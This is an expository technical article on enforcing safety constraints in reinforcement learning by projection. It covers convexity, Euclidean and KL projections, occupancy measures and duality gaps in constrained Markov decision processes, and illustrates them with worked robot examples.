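# Projecting Learned Policies onto Safety Constraints: When the Geometry Allows It and What Fails When It Does Not

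## Policies, safety sets and projections

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network in current systems, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A robot's policy turns sensor readings into probabilities over motor commands, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into probabilities over the next word. Developers train policies to earn reward, but a policy that earns a lot of reward can still do things its operators want to rule out, such as driving too close to people. So developers add a safety constraint. The safety set is everything that satisfies the constraint.

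One way to enforce a safety constraint is projection, which replaces a policy that may be unsafe with the nearest policy in the safety set. Engineers also project the weights of a network, the hidden states inside a language model, and single actions just before a robot carries them out. In each case, someone has to choose what counts as a point and how to measure the distance between two points in order to define "nearest".

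The best-known alternative to projection subtracts a weighted copy of the safety cost from the reward and trains on the difference. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that tuning the weight can take a lot of work. Projection needs no such weight, but it does need a nearest safe point to exist, and it is much more useful if a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output. Both conditions depend on the shape of the safety set. The most important property is convexity, which means that the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

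### A robot with a cost limit

One of Yang and colleagues' test tasks will serve as an example throughout. A simulated robot earns reward for gathering green apples but may collect only a limited number of red fruit, which count as the cost.

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total. For a policy π the expected cost is

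J(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where cₜ is the cost at step t and E is the average over many runs. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. The constraint is J(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. A robot may have several costs (red fruit, collisions, battery use), each with its own limit. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on training under constraints, accordingly defines the safe policies as those whose expected costs all stay within their limits.

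Two details of this definition cause trouble in practice. The first is the scale of the limit. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted total per run, while the algorithm may compute a discounted cost, and the two numbers have to be on the same scale. Suppose the robot picks up a red fruit on one step in ten, so it collects 100 in a run of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is only about 10. If the operator meant a limit of 25 red fruit per run but the software compares 25 with the discounted cost, the robot passes despite collecting four times the limit.

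The limit also applies only to the expected cost, which is an average over runs. A robot that collects no red fruit on 99 runs and fifty on the hundredth averages half a fruit per run, so it satisfies a limit of 0.5. That may be acceptable if the cost counts bruised fruit, but not if it counts collisions. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes the expected-cost constraint from three stricter ones: a chance constraint caps the probability of a bad outcome, a state-wise constraint applies at each state, and an almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes another option, which replaces the average with a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few per cent of runs. For the robot above, the average over the worst one per cent is fifty. Even an exact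 projection onto an expected-cost limit gives none of these stronger guarantees.

In a single-decision version of the problem, the robot faces a patch of red fruit and has three moves. Turning away collects none, skirting the edge collects one, and driving straight through collects two. Its policy gives these moves probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. This exceeds the limit of 0.5, so the policy is unsafe, though only moderately.

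The safety set here is convex. If a fair coin decides which of two safe policies the robot follows, the probability of each move is the average of the two policies' probabilities, and the expected cost is the average of their expected costs. If neither expected cost exceeds 0.5, the average does not either. The cost limit also forms a flat boundary in the space of policies, because expected cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Over many steps, the policy's early choices change which states it meets later, so expected cost depends on products of probabilities and is no longer a weighted sum of them. Describing the policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state-action pair, makes expected cost a weighted sum again.

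### Projecting onto a half-space

Everything on one side of a flat boundary is a half-space. It is the simplest convex set to project onto, and most practical methods come down to it sooner or later. Write the half-space as all points x with a·x ≤ b. Here a is a list of numbers, one per coordinate, and a·x means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up. The Euclidean projection, meaning the nearest point in ordinary straight-line distance, is

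x − max(0, (a·x − b)/|a|²) a

In the formula, a·x − b is the amount by which x violates the constraint. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary, so moving against it is the shortest way back. Moving from x to x − ta lowers a·x by t|a|², so t = (a·x − b)/|a|² brings x exactly to the boundary. If x already satisfies the constraint, a·x − b is zero or negative, so the maximum is 0 and x stays where it is.

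For example, the point (2, 1) violates the constraint that its coordinates add up to at most 1. Here a = (1, 1), b = 1 and |a|² = 2. The sum is 3, so the overshoot is 2, and t = 2/2 = 1. The projection is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the starting point. The boundary point (0.5, 0.5) is farther away, at a distance of 1.58.

A different distance gives a different answer. Yang and colleagues apply the formula to the weights of a network, with a matrix L that sets how expensive it is to move in each direction:

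x − max(0, (a·x − b)/(a·L⁻¹a)) L⁻¹a

When L is the identity matrix, this is the Euclidean formula. If squared movement in the second coordinate is instead weighted four times as heavily as in the first, the same starting point (2, 1) goes to (0.4, 0.6), and most of the correction falls on the first coordinate. Both answers satisfy the constraint exactly, so the choice of distance determines which parts of the original behaviour are preserved.

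### Projecting with KL divergence

Straight-line distance is a slightly odd way to compare probabilities. Going from 0.50 to 0.49 barely changes a robot's behaviour, while going from 0.01 to 0 removes an option altogether, and Euclidean distance treats the two changes as equal. Researchers therefore often use a Bregman divergence, a measure of difference built from a convex function f:

D(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − ∇f(y)·(x − y)

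In words: draw the tangent to f at y, and measure how far f lies above that tangent at x. Bauschke, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets*, list the standard cases. If f(x) is half the squared length of x, then D(x, y) is half the squared Euclidean distance. If f is the sum of xᵢ ln xᵢ − xᵢ, the result is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which for two probability distributions is

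D(q, p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, it is 1.61 in one order and 0.64 in the other. The term "KL projection" is therefore ambiguous until the order is specified. The usual convention, used here unless otherwise stated, is to choose the safe policy q that minimizes D(q, p), where p is the original policy.

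For an expected-cost limit this projection has a neat form. The task is to minimise Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) while the probabilities qᵢ add up to 1 and the expected cost Σ qᵢcᵢ is at most d. Attach a multiplier λ to the cost limit and ν to the requirement that the probabilities add up, and set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero:

ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1 + λcᵢ + ν = 0

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(−λcᵢ)/Z

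where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The projection multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × cost) and rescales. If the original policy is already within the limit, λ is 0 and nothing changes. Otherwise λ takes the value that brings the expected cost down to exactly d. Finding it is easy, because the expected cost falls steadily as λ rises (its slope is minus the variance of the cost), and a simple search by halving will do.

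For the robot at the fruit patch, λ is about 0.362. The three multipliers are 1, 0.696 and 0.485, which turn (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.209, 0.097). Dividing by their sum, 0.806, gives roughly (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), with an expected cost of 0.5.

Euclidean projection adjusts the same policy's action probabilities by subtraction, whereas KL projection adjusts them by multiplication. The table compares the two projections at the original limit and at a tighter one.

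| Policy | Turn away (cost 0) | Skirt (cost 1) | Drive through (cost 2) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| KL projection, limit 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean projection, limit 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| KL projection, limit 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Euclidean projection, limit 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 |

At the tighter limit, Euclidean projection removes the move that counts most against the limit. KL projection leaves that move a small probability, which helps exploration but is a problem if the operator wanted to rule the move out.

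Because KL projection multiplies the original probabilities, it cannot give any probability to an action that the original policy never takes. If the robot's probabilities were (0, 0.6, 0.4), no reweighting could push its expected cost below 1, and the KL projection onto a limit of 0.5 would not exist, even though turning away has zero cost. Euclidean projection would give turning away some probability. Neural policies rarely output an exact zero, but a safe action with a probability of one in a billion leads to a very large λ and numerically unstable arithmetic.

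### What convexity buys

Every point has exactly one nearest point in a closed convex set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and without that there may be no nearest point. For example, if two coordinates must add up to strictly less than 1, the point (2, 1) has no nearest safe point, because for any safe point there is another slightly closer to (2, 1).

The projection of x onto a convex set is unique. If x had two nearest points in the set, both at distance D and a distance g apart, their midpoint would also belong to the set by convexity. The midpoint's squared distance from x would be D² − g²/4, which is less than D², so the two points could not be nearest.

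The projection onto a convex set also has a useful description in terms of angles, which *Graph splitting algorithms for inconsistent feasibility problems* (2026) gives in the language of normal cones. A safe point z is the Euclidean projection of x exactly when

(x − z)·(s − z) ≤ 0 for every safe point s

The direction from z to any other safe point makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from z to x. In the half-space example, z was (1, 0) and x − z was (1, 1), so the condition requires every safe point's coordinates to add up to at most 1, which is the original constraint.

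From this one can derive the most valuable property of Euclidean projection. Take a second point y with projection w. Apply the angle condition at z with w as the safe point, apply it at w with z as the safe point, and add the two inequalities. The result is

|w − z|² ≤ (y − x)·(w − z)

The right-hand side is at most |y − x| times |w − z|, so |w − z| ≤ |y − x|. Two projected points are therefore never farther apart than the originals, and a map with this property is called nonexpansive. Maps that satisfy the slightly stronger inequality before the last step are called firmly nonexpansive. If a sensor error moves the robot's proposed action by one centimetre, the projected action moves by at most one centimetre. Repeated projection does not amplify errors either.

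KL projection onto a convex set is also unique, under mild conditions, and it is continuous, so nearby policies have nearby projections. But it is not nonexpansive, meaning that it can move two policies further apart. Suppose two robots can each go left for free, go right for free, or drive through the fruit at a cost of 1. Both drive through with probability 0.9. The first goes left with probability 0.01 and right with probability 0.09, and the second has these reversed. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.18. If the expected cost is limited to 0.5, projection lowers the probability of driving through to 0.5 and multiplies the other two probabilities by five, so the first policy becomes (0.05, 0.45, 0.5) and the second (0.45, 0.05, 0.5). The divergence grows fivefold to 0.88, and the straight-line distance also grows fivefold, because the policies differ only in the probabilities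 that were scaled up.

What KL projection has instead is a Pythagorean inequality. If q is the projection of p onto a convex safety set, then for every safe policy s

D(s, p) ≥ D(s, q) + D(q, p)

The proof starts from the Bregman counterpart of the angle condition, which Bauschke and colleagues state with ∇f(p) − ∇f(q) in place of x − z. Expanding the divergences from their definition gives D(s, p) − D(s, q) − D(q, p) = −(∇f(p) − ∇f(q))·(s − q), which is nonnegative by the angle condition.

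In the fruit example, the policy s that always turns away has a divergence of 0.693 from the original policy and 0.477 from the projected policy. The projected policy's divergence from the original is 0.035, so the two steps total 0.512. The slack in the inequality is the difference between 0.693 and 0.512, which is 0.181. It equals λ times 0.5, the amount by which s is under the limit. For a safe policy exactly on the limit, the slack is zero and the two sides are equal.

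So projecting brings the policy closer, in this sense, to every safe policy. That is a strong guarantee, but it compares a projected policy with one that is already safe, and it doesn't limit how projection changes the distance between two unsafe ones. Researchers sometimes confuse the two properties. Yang and colleagues attribute their performance bounds to a projection that is "non-expansive", but the proof in their supplement uses the Pythagorean inequality, with the current safe policy as s. The mislabelling doesn't invalidate the proof, at least on this point, because the current policy is in the safety set in the case they treat there. But anyone who assumed non-expansiveness in a different argument could be relying on something false.

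### Unique nearest points require convexity

For Euclidean distance in finite dimensions, a nonempty closed safety set gives every point of the space a unique nearest point if and only if the set is convex. Mathematicians call sets with this property Chebyshev sets. L. N. H. Bunt and Theodore Motzkin independently proved in the 1930s that convexity is necessary, as Bauschke, Macklem and Wang (2018) recount in *Chebyshev Sets, Klee Sets, and Chebyshev Centers with respect to Bregman Distances*.

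The theorem requires the set to be closed and every point of the space to have a unique nearest point in it. It is restricted to finite dimensions because the general case has not been settled. Victor Klee asked in 1961 whether the theorem extends to every Hilbert space, a generalization of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and *On disjoint tilings of ℓ₁(κ) by star-shaped bodies* (2026) still listed this as a well-known open problem in September 2026. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) gives a partial answer, with a proof for sets that are weakly closed, a stronger requirement than being closed. The restriction doesn't affect a network's weights, since even a trillion weights make a finite-dimensional space. It does matter when a policy over a continuous range of situations is treated as a function, because the space of such functions is generally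 infinite-dimensional.

Bauschke, Wang and colleagues proved a Bregman version. They assume that f is smooth and strictly convex in a suitable sense (a "Legendre" function) and grows faster than any straight line, and that the safety set is closed and lies inside the region where f is differentiable. If every point of that region then has a unique nearest point in the set, the set is convex. KL divergence meets the conditions on f. For KL, lying inside the region means that every policy in the set gives every action a positive probability.

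The order of the arguments matters here too. The theorem fails for reverse KL divergence, where the candidate is the second argument. Bauschke and colleagues give the counterexample of the curve of points (u, u²) for u between 1 and e. This set is not convex, but every point with positive coordinates has a unique nearest point on it in the reverse order. This is because reverse KL projection works on logarithms, and the logarithms of the points on this curve form a straight segment. (The points are not probability distributions, since their coordinates do not add up to 1, but the theorem covers positive vectors in general.) So knowing that KL projection onto a safety set is always unique is not enough to conclude that the set is convex, without also knowing the order of the arguments.

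### The outside of a disc

A simple example of a non-convex safety set is the space around an obstacle. If a robot must stay at least one metre from a post at (0, 0), the safe positions are those on or outside the circle of radius 1 centred on the post. This set is closed but not convex, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both safe and the straight line between them runs through the post.

A planner proposes a position for the robot. If it is less than one metre from the post, a projection step moves it to the nearest safe position, which is straight out from the post on a circle of radius one metre. With the post at the origin and distances in metres, (0, 0.01) goes to (0, 1) and (0, −0.01) goes to (0, −1), so two proposals two centimetres apart end up two metres apart, on opposite sides of the post. At the post itself, every point on the circle is equally near, so the software has to pick one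 by an arbitrary rule.

The projection is sensitive to noise near a tie, even though exact ties are rare. Here the tie occurs at just one point. More generally, the survey by Bauschke and colleagues includes the result that, under mild smoothness conditions on f, points with more than one nearest point form a set of measure zero, even when the safety set is not convex. A proposal drawn at random will therefore almost never hit an exact tie. But the projection jumps at a tie, and a little noise is enough to carry a nearby proposal across. For the disc, two proposals at the same distance r from the post have projections 1/r times as far apart, which is a factor of 100 at r = 0.01.

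Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose the planner alternates between the two proposals and the controller smooths its output by averaging the corrected positions. Both corrected positions are safe, but their average is the position of the post. This cannot happen in a convex set, which contains every average of its points. *Zero temperature versus long time for diffusions driven by metric projections* (2026), a mathematical study of random motion pulled towards a set, encounters the same problem, since the average of past projections may lie far from a non-convex set even though every projection lies in it.

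Any correction rule that leaves safe positions alone and moves every unsafe position to a safe one must jump somewhere inside the circle, because a classical theorem of topology shows that no continuous map can send a disc onto its rim while keeping each point on the rim fixed. The designer can choose where the jump happens, for instance by always passing the post on the left, but cannot remove it.

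How much this matters depends on how far inside the circle the proposals fall. A proposal five centimetres inside has r = 0.95, where the amplification is only about 5%. A method that starts from a safe position and takes short steps may never be noticeably affected by the nonconvexity of its safety set. A method that accepts proposals from anywhere will eventually receive one near the centre, where the amplification is much larger.

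## Choosing the space in which the safety set is convex

Whether a safety set is convex depends on the coordinates. The safe positions around the post are not convex in ordinary x and y coordinates. In polar coordinates, which describe each position by its angle and its distance r from the post, the same requirement is r ≥ 1, which is a half-space. The point halfway between one metre north and one metre south is now one metre east, which is safe. But the projection still jumps at the post, because the angle is undefined there and two nearby proposals on opposite sides get very different angles. A change of coordinates only helps if it keeps nearby proposals close together in the region where the policy makes them.

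A set can be tested for convexity by checking the points between two safe members, preferably ones that are safe for different reasons. One unsafe point between them proves that the set is not convex. A closed set is convex if it contains the midpoint of every pair of its members, so a hundred successful midpoint checks do not prove that it is convex.

Even for a single decision, the same safety requirement can define a convex set in one space and a non-convex set in another. Neural policies usually compute a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Suppose a robot can go left, go right or drive through the fruit, and may drive through with probability at most 0.1. Two safe policies have probabilities (0.89, 0.01, 0.10) and (0.01, 0.89, 0.10), in that order. Averaging their probabilities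 gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), which is also safe, as any average of safe policies would be, because the limit defines a half-space in probabilities. Averaging their scores and then applying softmax gives about (0.33, 0.33, 0.35), which exceeds the limit, so the set of safe scores is not convex.

### A hazard that takes two decisions

With more than one decision, the safety set may not be convex in the probabilities either. Suppose a robot picks up a canister of solvent with probability p and, if it does, opens it with probability q. Opening the canister causes one unit of harm, so the expected harm is pq, which must not exceed 0.2.

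The policy (p, q) = (1, 0) always picks up the canister and never opens it. The policy (0, 1) never picks it up but would open it if it did. Both have zero expected harm. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected harm of 0.25, so the safety set is not convex.

As a result, the policy (1, 1), which always picks up the canister and always opens it, has two nearest safe policies in Euclidean distance, roughly (0.72, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.72). The first usually picks up the canister and the second usually leaves it, and a tiny change in the starting policy determines which one the projection returns.

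*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) shows the same for softmax scores, with a utility that must be at least 0.9 in place of a cost. Two settings of the scores each reach about 0.92, but their midpoint reaches only 0.75. As in the canister problem, the cause is a product of two probabilities. The utility is 1 minus this product, which is 10/11 × 1/11 at either end and 1/2 × 1/2 in the middle. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that expected reward also need not be a concave function of the probabilities or of the scores, so standard convex optimisation doesn't apply to it.

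### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure gets rid of the product. Its entry for state s and action a is a discounted count of visits:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected cost is then the weighted sum Σ c(s, a) x(s, a). What remains is to find out which lists of numbers are occupancies of some policy. Every visit to a state s′ either happens at the start, with probability ρ(s′), or follows an earlier state and action. So every occupancy satisfies

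Σₐ x(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

for each state s′, and none of its entries is negative.

The converse also holds. Given non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations, define a policy by

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

For this policy, the equations become a linear system for the total visits to each state. When γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. The policy's true visits and the given numbers both solve it, so they are equal.

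For finite problems in which the policy observes the full state, the set of occupancies is therefore a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces (Müller and Montúfar, 2021, *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*). Each expected-cost limit intersects this polytope with a half-space, so the remaining set is still convex. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, call this set the safe occupancy set and use Bregman divergences on it. One of these is the KL divergence between two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the first policy visits, so the KL geometry described earlier has a natural counterpart here.

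Averaging two policies' occupancies corresponds to tossing a fair coin at the start of each episode and following one policy or the other until the end. The probability of each state-action pair at each step is then the average of its probabilities under the two policies, so the occupancy is the average too. The formula for π turns this average into a single policy that doesn't depend on the coin toss. In each state, it weights the two original policies by how often each visits that state.

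For the canister, there are two steps and no discounting, so the occupancies are plain probabilities:

| | Pick up | Leave | Open | Keep closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of these two occupancies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The limit is now "open ≤ 0.2", which is linear. The average in the third row corresponds to p = 0.5 and q = 0/0.5 = 0, a robot that picks up the canister half the time and never opens it. Only the first policy carries a canister, so it alone determines what the mixture does with one. The policy (0.5, 0.5), by contrast, makes an independent 50/50 choice at each decision. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that blending existing controllers at each decision can make the expected reward a non-concave function of the blending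 weights.

Projection also works better in occupancy coordinates, where the policy (1, 1) has only one nearest safe point in Euclidean distance. That point corresponds to p ≈ 0.73 and q ≈ 0.27.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this convexity to produce the final policy of a training run. Their algorithm averages the occupancies of the policies it ran and converts the average into a single policy. With high probability, every policy it ran was safe, so the average is too. The algorithm requires knowing at least one strictly safe policy and its costs before training starts.

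Occupancy coordinates have two drawbacks. First, there is one for every state-action pair, and a robot whose state has ten components with ten levels each already has ten billion states. Second, the conversion back to a policy is undefined in states that the policy never visits. For example, the policies (0, 1) and (0, 0) have identical occupancies because neither robot ever picks up a canister, but if handed one, the first robot would open it and the second wouldn't. Müller and Montúfar rule this out by assuming that every policy visits every state with positive probability. With discounting, it is enough for episodes to start in every state with positive probability.

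### Network weights

Weights are the coordinates that training actually changes, and for most requirements they are a poor choice for convexity. Take a small network with one input z, two hidden units and one output:

f(z) = v₁ max(0, w₁z) + v₂ max(0, w₂z)

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is max(0, z) − max(0, −z), which equals z. Swapping the two hidden units gives w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still z because the order of the units doesn't affect the sum. But averaging the two sets of weights gives w = (0, 0) and v = (0, 0), and the output is then zero for every input.

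If z measures how far the robot has drifted towards a wall and f(z) is its steering correction, both original networks steer away correctly. But averaging their weights gives a network that never steers. Any steering requirement that the two original networks satisfy and the averaged network violates therefore makes the set of safe weights non-convex.

The same argument works for larger networks. If a layer has n hidden units, shifting them round one place at a time gives n versions of the network. Averaging the weights of these versions gives every unit in the layer the same weights, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. If the set of safe weights were convex, it would have to include this averaged network. The averaged network might meet a very loose requirement, but it will not meet a requirement to do something difficult safely.

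The swapped copies are usually far apart in weight space, so an algorithm that takes small steps from one of them may never come near the unsafe region in between. The shape of the safe region near a trained language model's weights has to be measured, as discussed later. In one special case, the safe region is convex. If training changes only the final layer of a network that outputs a steering angle, the angle in any given situation is a weighted sum of the trainable weights, so capping it restricts those weights to a half-space, which is convex.

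### Which requirements are linear in occupancy

Expected-cost limits are the easy case. Other requirements may need extra information in the state, and some are not convex even then.

| Requirement | Extra information in the state | Convex in occupancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most d | None | Yes |
| Expected cost at a particular step at most d | Step number | Yes |
| Never take action a in state s | None | Yes |
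| Chance of ever failing at most δ | Flag for an earlier failure | Yes |
| Chance that total cost exceeds k at most δ | Cost so far | Yes |
| Variance of total cost at most v | Cost so far | No |
| Average cost of the worst runs at most k | Cost so far | No |

Forbidding a state-action pair means setting x(s, a) = 0, which is a linear equation. This gives a much stronger guarantee than an ordinary cost limit. When costs cannot be negative, limiting the expected cost to zero makes the cost zero with probability one. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that limits on expected cost give only probabilistic safety, which is true of positive limits but not of this one.

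The occupancy alone cannot determine the chance of ever failing. Suppose a robot passes a post twice in each run. One controller tosses a fair coin at the start and clips the post either both times or neither time. Another clips it with probability 0.5 on each pass, independently. Both controllers have the same occupancy and clip the post once per run on average, but the chance of at least one collision is 0.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

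The remedy is to add a flag to the state that switches on at the first collision, and to assign a cost of 1 only to a collision that occurs while the flag is off. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the chance of ever colliding, and a limit on that chance is linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged state space. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) tests a limit of this general kind on a grid-world agent that must avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The policy must be able to read the flag, for reasons given below. Each new flag can double the number of states.

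Recording the cost so far makes the distribution of the total cost linear in occupancy. Chance constraints therefore become linear, but variance limits still aren't convex. A policy that always costs 0 and a policy that always costs 4 both have zero variance, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives a variance of 4. Variance is the mean of the squared cost minus the square of the mean cost. The first term is linear in occupancy and subtracting the second makes the variance concave, so a mixture of policies has at least the weighted average of their variances.

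Tail averages, also called conditional value at risk, fail in the same way. Take the average over the worst 50% of runs. A policy with a sure cost of 4 has a tail average of 4. A policy with a 25% chance of costing 8, and otherwise no cost, also has a tail average of 4, because its worst half consists equally of 8s and 0s. An even mixture of the two costs 8 with probability 0.125, 4 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its worst half contains all of the 8s and three quarters of the 4s, so the tail average is

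(0.125 × 8 + 0.375 × 4) / 0.5 = 5

Both policies satisfy a limit of 4 and the mixture breaks it.

The finance result that conditional value at risk is convex is correct but easy to misapply here, because it concerns averaging costs within each outcome rather than choosing a policy at random. An investor who puts half of the money in each asset bears half of each cost in every outcome. In the example, that investor would pay 6 with probability 0.25 and 2 otherwise, for a tail average of 4. A robot that tosses a coin to choose a policy bears the full cost of whichever one it picks. A limit on variance or on a tail average therefore needs a convex substitute, such as the inner approximations discussed later.

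### When no allowed policy matches the mixture

All of this assumes that the policy may choose any action probabilities in any state. Li and colleagues note that their convexity result depends on this assumption, and two common restrictions on the policy invalidate the result.

One exception is partial observation, where the right space can be the action probability instead of the occupancy. Suppose the robot can't tell whether it is carrying a canister. It has one button, which picks up a canister if the robot has none and opens the canister if it has one, so it has to press the button with the same probability in both situations. Then p = q, the expected harm is p², and the safe policies are those with p up to about 0.447. These probabilities form an interval, which is convex, but the occupancies (p, 1 − p, p², p(1 − p)) lie on a curve, which is not. Averaging the occupancies for p = 0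 and p = 0.4 gives a policy that picks up with probability 0.2 and opens with probability 0.4, which this robot can't follow because it can't tell the two situations apart.

Müller and Montúfar show that, in general, the occupancies of policies without memory form the usual polytope restricted by polynomial equations and inequalities, whose degree grows with the number of states that could have produced the same observation. Memory would restore convexity, since a robot that remembers its coin toss can carry out any mixture of policies. But with unlimited memory, the state becomes a probability distribution over the original states, and finding the best policy over an infinite horizon is undecidable.

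A limited network class causes the same problem. Paternain and colleagues point out that networks for continuous actions commonly output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. If one such policy steers 30 degrees left of a post and another steers 30 degrees right, an equal mixture of the two has a peak on each side. A bell curve has only one peak, and the bell curve with the mixture's mean and variance peaks straight ahead, at the post.

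### What zero duality gap rescues

Given how easily convexity fails, it may seem surprising that subtracting a weighted cost from the reward works as well as it does. Many of these penalty methods adjust the weight, or multiplier, λ during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Write R(π) for expected reward and define

D(λ) = max over π of [R(π) − λ(J(π) − d)]

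A safe policy has J(π) ≤ d, so the penalty term never lowers its score. D(λ) is therefore at least the best reward of any safe policy, for every multiplier λ. The duality gap is the smallest value of D(λ) minus that best safe reward. In a non-convex problem the gap can be positive, in which case no multiplier makes D(λ) equal the best safe reward.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained Markov decision processes, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every limit. Let P(d) be the best reward available under limit d. Averaging the occupancies of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that earns the average reward and meets the average limit, so P is a concave function of d. A concave function has a straight line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, and the slope of that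 line is the multiplier that makes the gap zero.

Zero duality gap means the best safe reward can still be calculated from the dual problem, even though the original problem is non-convex in the policy's probabilities. It doesn't make the set of safe policies convex. The policy (1, 1) in the canister problem still has two nearest safe policies, and the average of two safe networks can still be unsafe. Zero duality gap therefore doesn't justify a projection in policy or weight space.

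Even the right multiplier does not always lead to a safe policy. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for opening the canister, which still causes one unit of harm. The best safe reward is 0.2, and λ = 1 gives that value. But at λ = 1 the reward and the penalty cancel, so every policy gets the same score. The best policy always opens the canister if λ is slightly lower and never opens it if λ is slightly higher.

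Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues give a less artificial example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. The multipliers that close the gap are both 1, and with those values every policy is optimal. When they trained an agent with a standard penalty method, the policy kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it, so individual policies failed the requirement even though the average over time satisfied it. They instead make the multipliers an input to the policy and keep updating them after deployment, and they prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. Averaging the trained policies would also work, but it requires storing all of them, because averaging their parameters is a different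 operation, as the network with swapped hidden units shows.

The proof also needs an allowed policy that carries out the mixture, and the gap can be positive without one. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor are safe if both keep left or both keep right. They stay safe if one shared coin flip picks the side for both, but they collide half the time if each flips its own coin. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that constrained problems with several agents can have a strictly positive gap. Uncertain dynamics can have the same effect, because the policy that reproduces a mixture depends on the transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive but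 disappears when the upper and lower bounds on a transition probability are equal.

In a finite problem, deterministic policies cannot randomize between actions, and finding the best safe one is NP-complete. But Rozada, Ding and colleagues (*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, 2024) prove that the duality gap is zero in continuous spaces if no single state ever has positive probability. Roughly speaking, natural randomness in the state can replace randomness in the policy, since a robot can turn left or right depending on a distant decimal place of its position. This makes the set of achievable reward and cost pairs convex, but not the set of policies, so the result doesn't supply a projection either.

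For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose that for every possible policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total, even in the worst state. The optimal dual value for the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + ΛB) ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the per-step reward and constraint signals and Λ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. With B₀ = B = Λ = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2, against a maximum total reward of 100. With ε = 0.1 it is 20. The condition on ε is demanding because it covers every policy and every state, and bell-curve policies don't come close to meeting it. In the bridge experiment, the gap grew as the authors made the policy coarser, and the coarsest version never learned to do the task. The bound also concerns the value of the dual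 problem, so it doesn't certify that the policy in hand at the end of training is safe.

Later work covers the training process. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* shows that, for smooth parameterised policies, including some neural networks, the average violation over T training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, down to a floor set by estimation error and the limits of the policy class. Aiming for a slightly stricter limit can bring the bound on average violation to zero when those errors are small. But the average can meet the limit while many individual policies violate it. If half of the policies have an expected harm of 0.4 and the other half have none, the average meets the limit of 0.2, but a policy picked at random is unsafe half the time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, raise this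 objection to guarantees for mixtures of policies and prove a guarantee for the final policy instead. They add a small bonus for randomness, which leaves a single best policy for each multiplier and so removes ties like the one in the canister problem.

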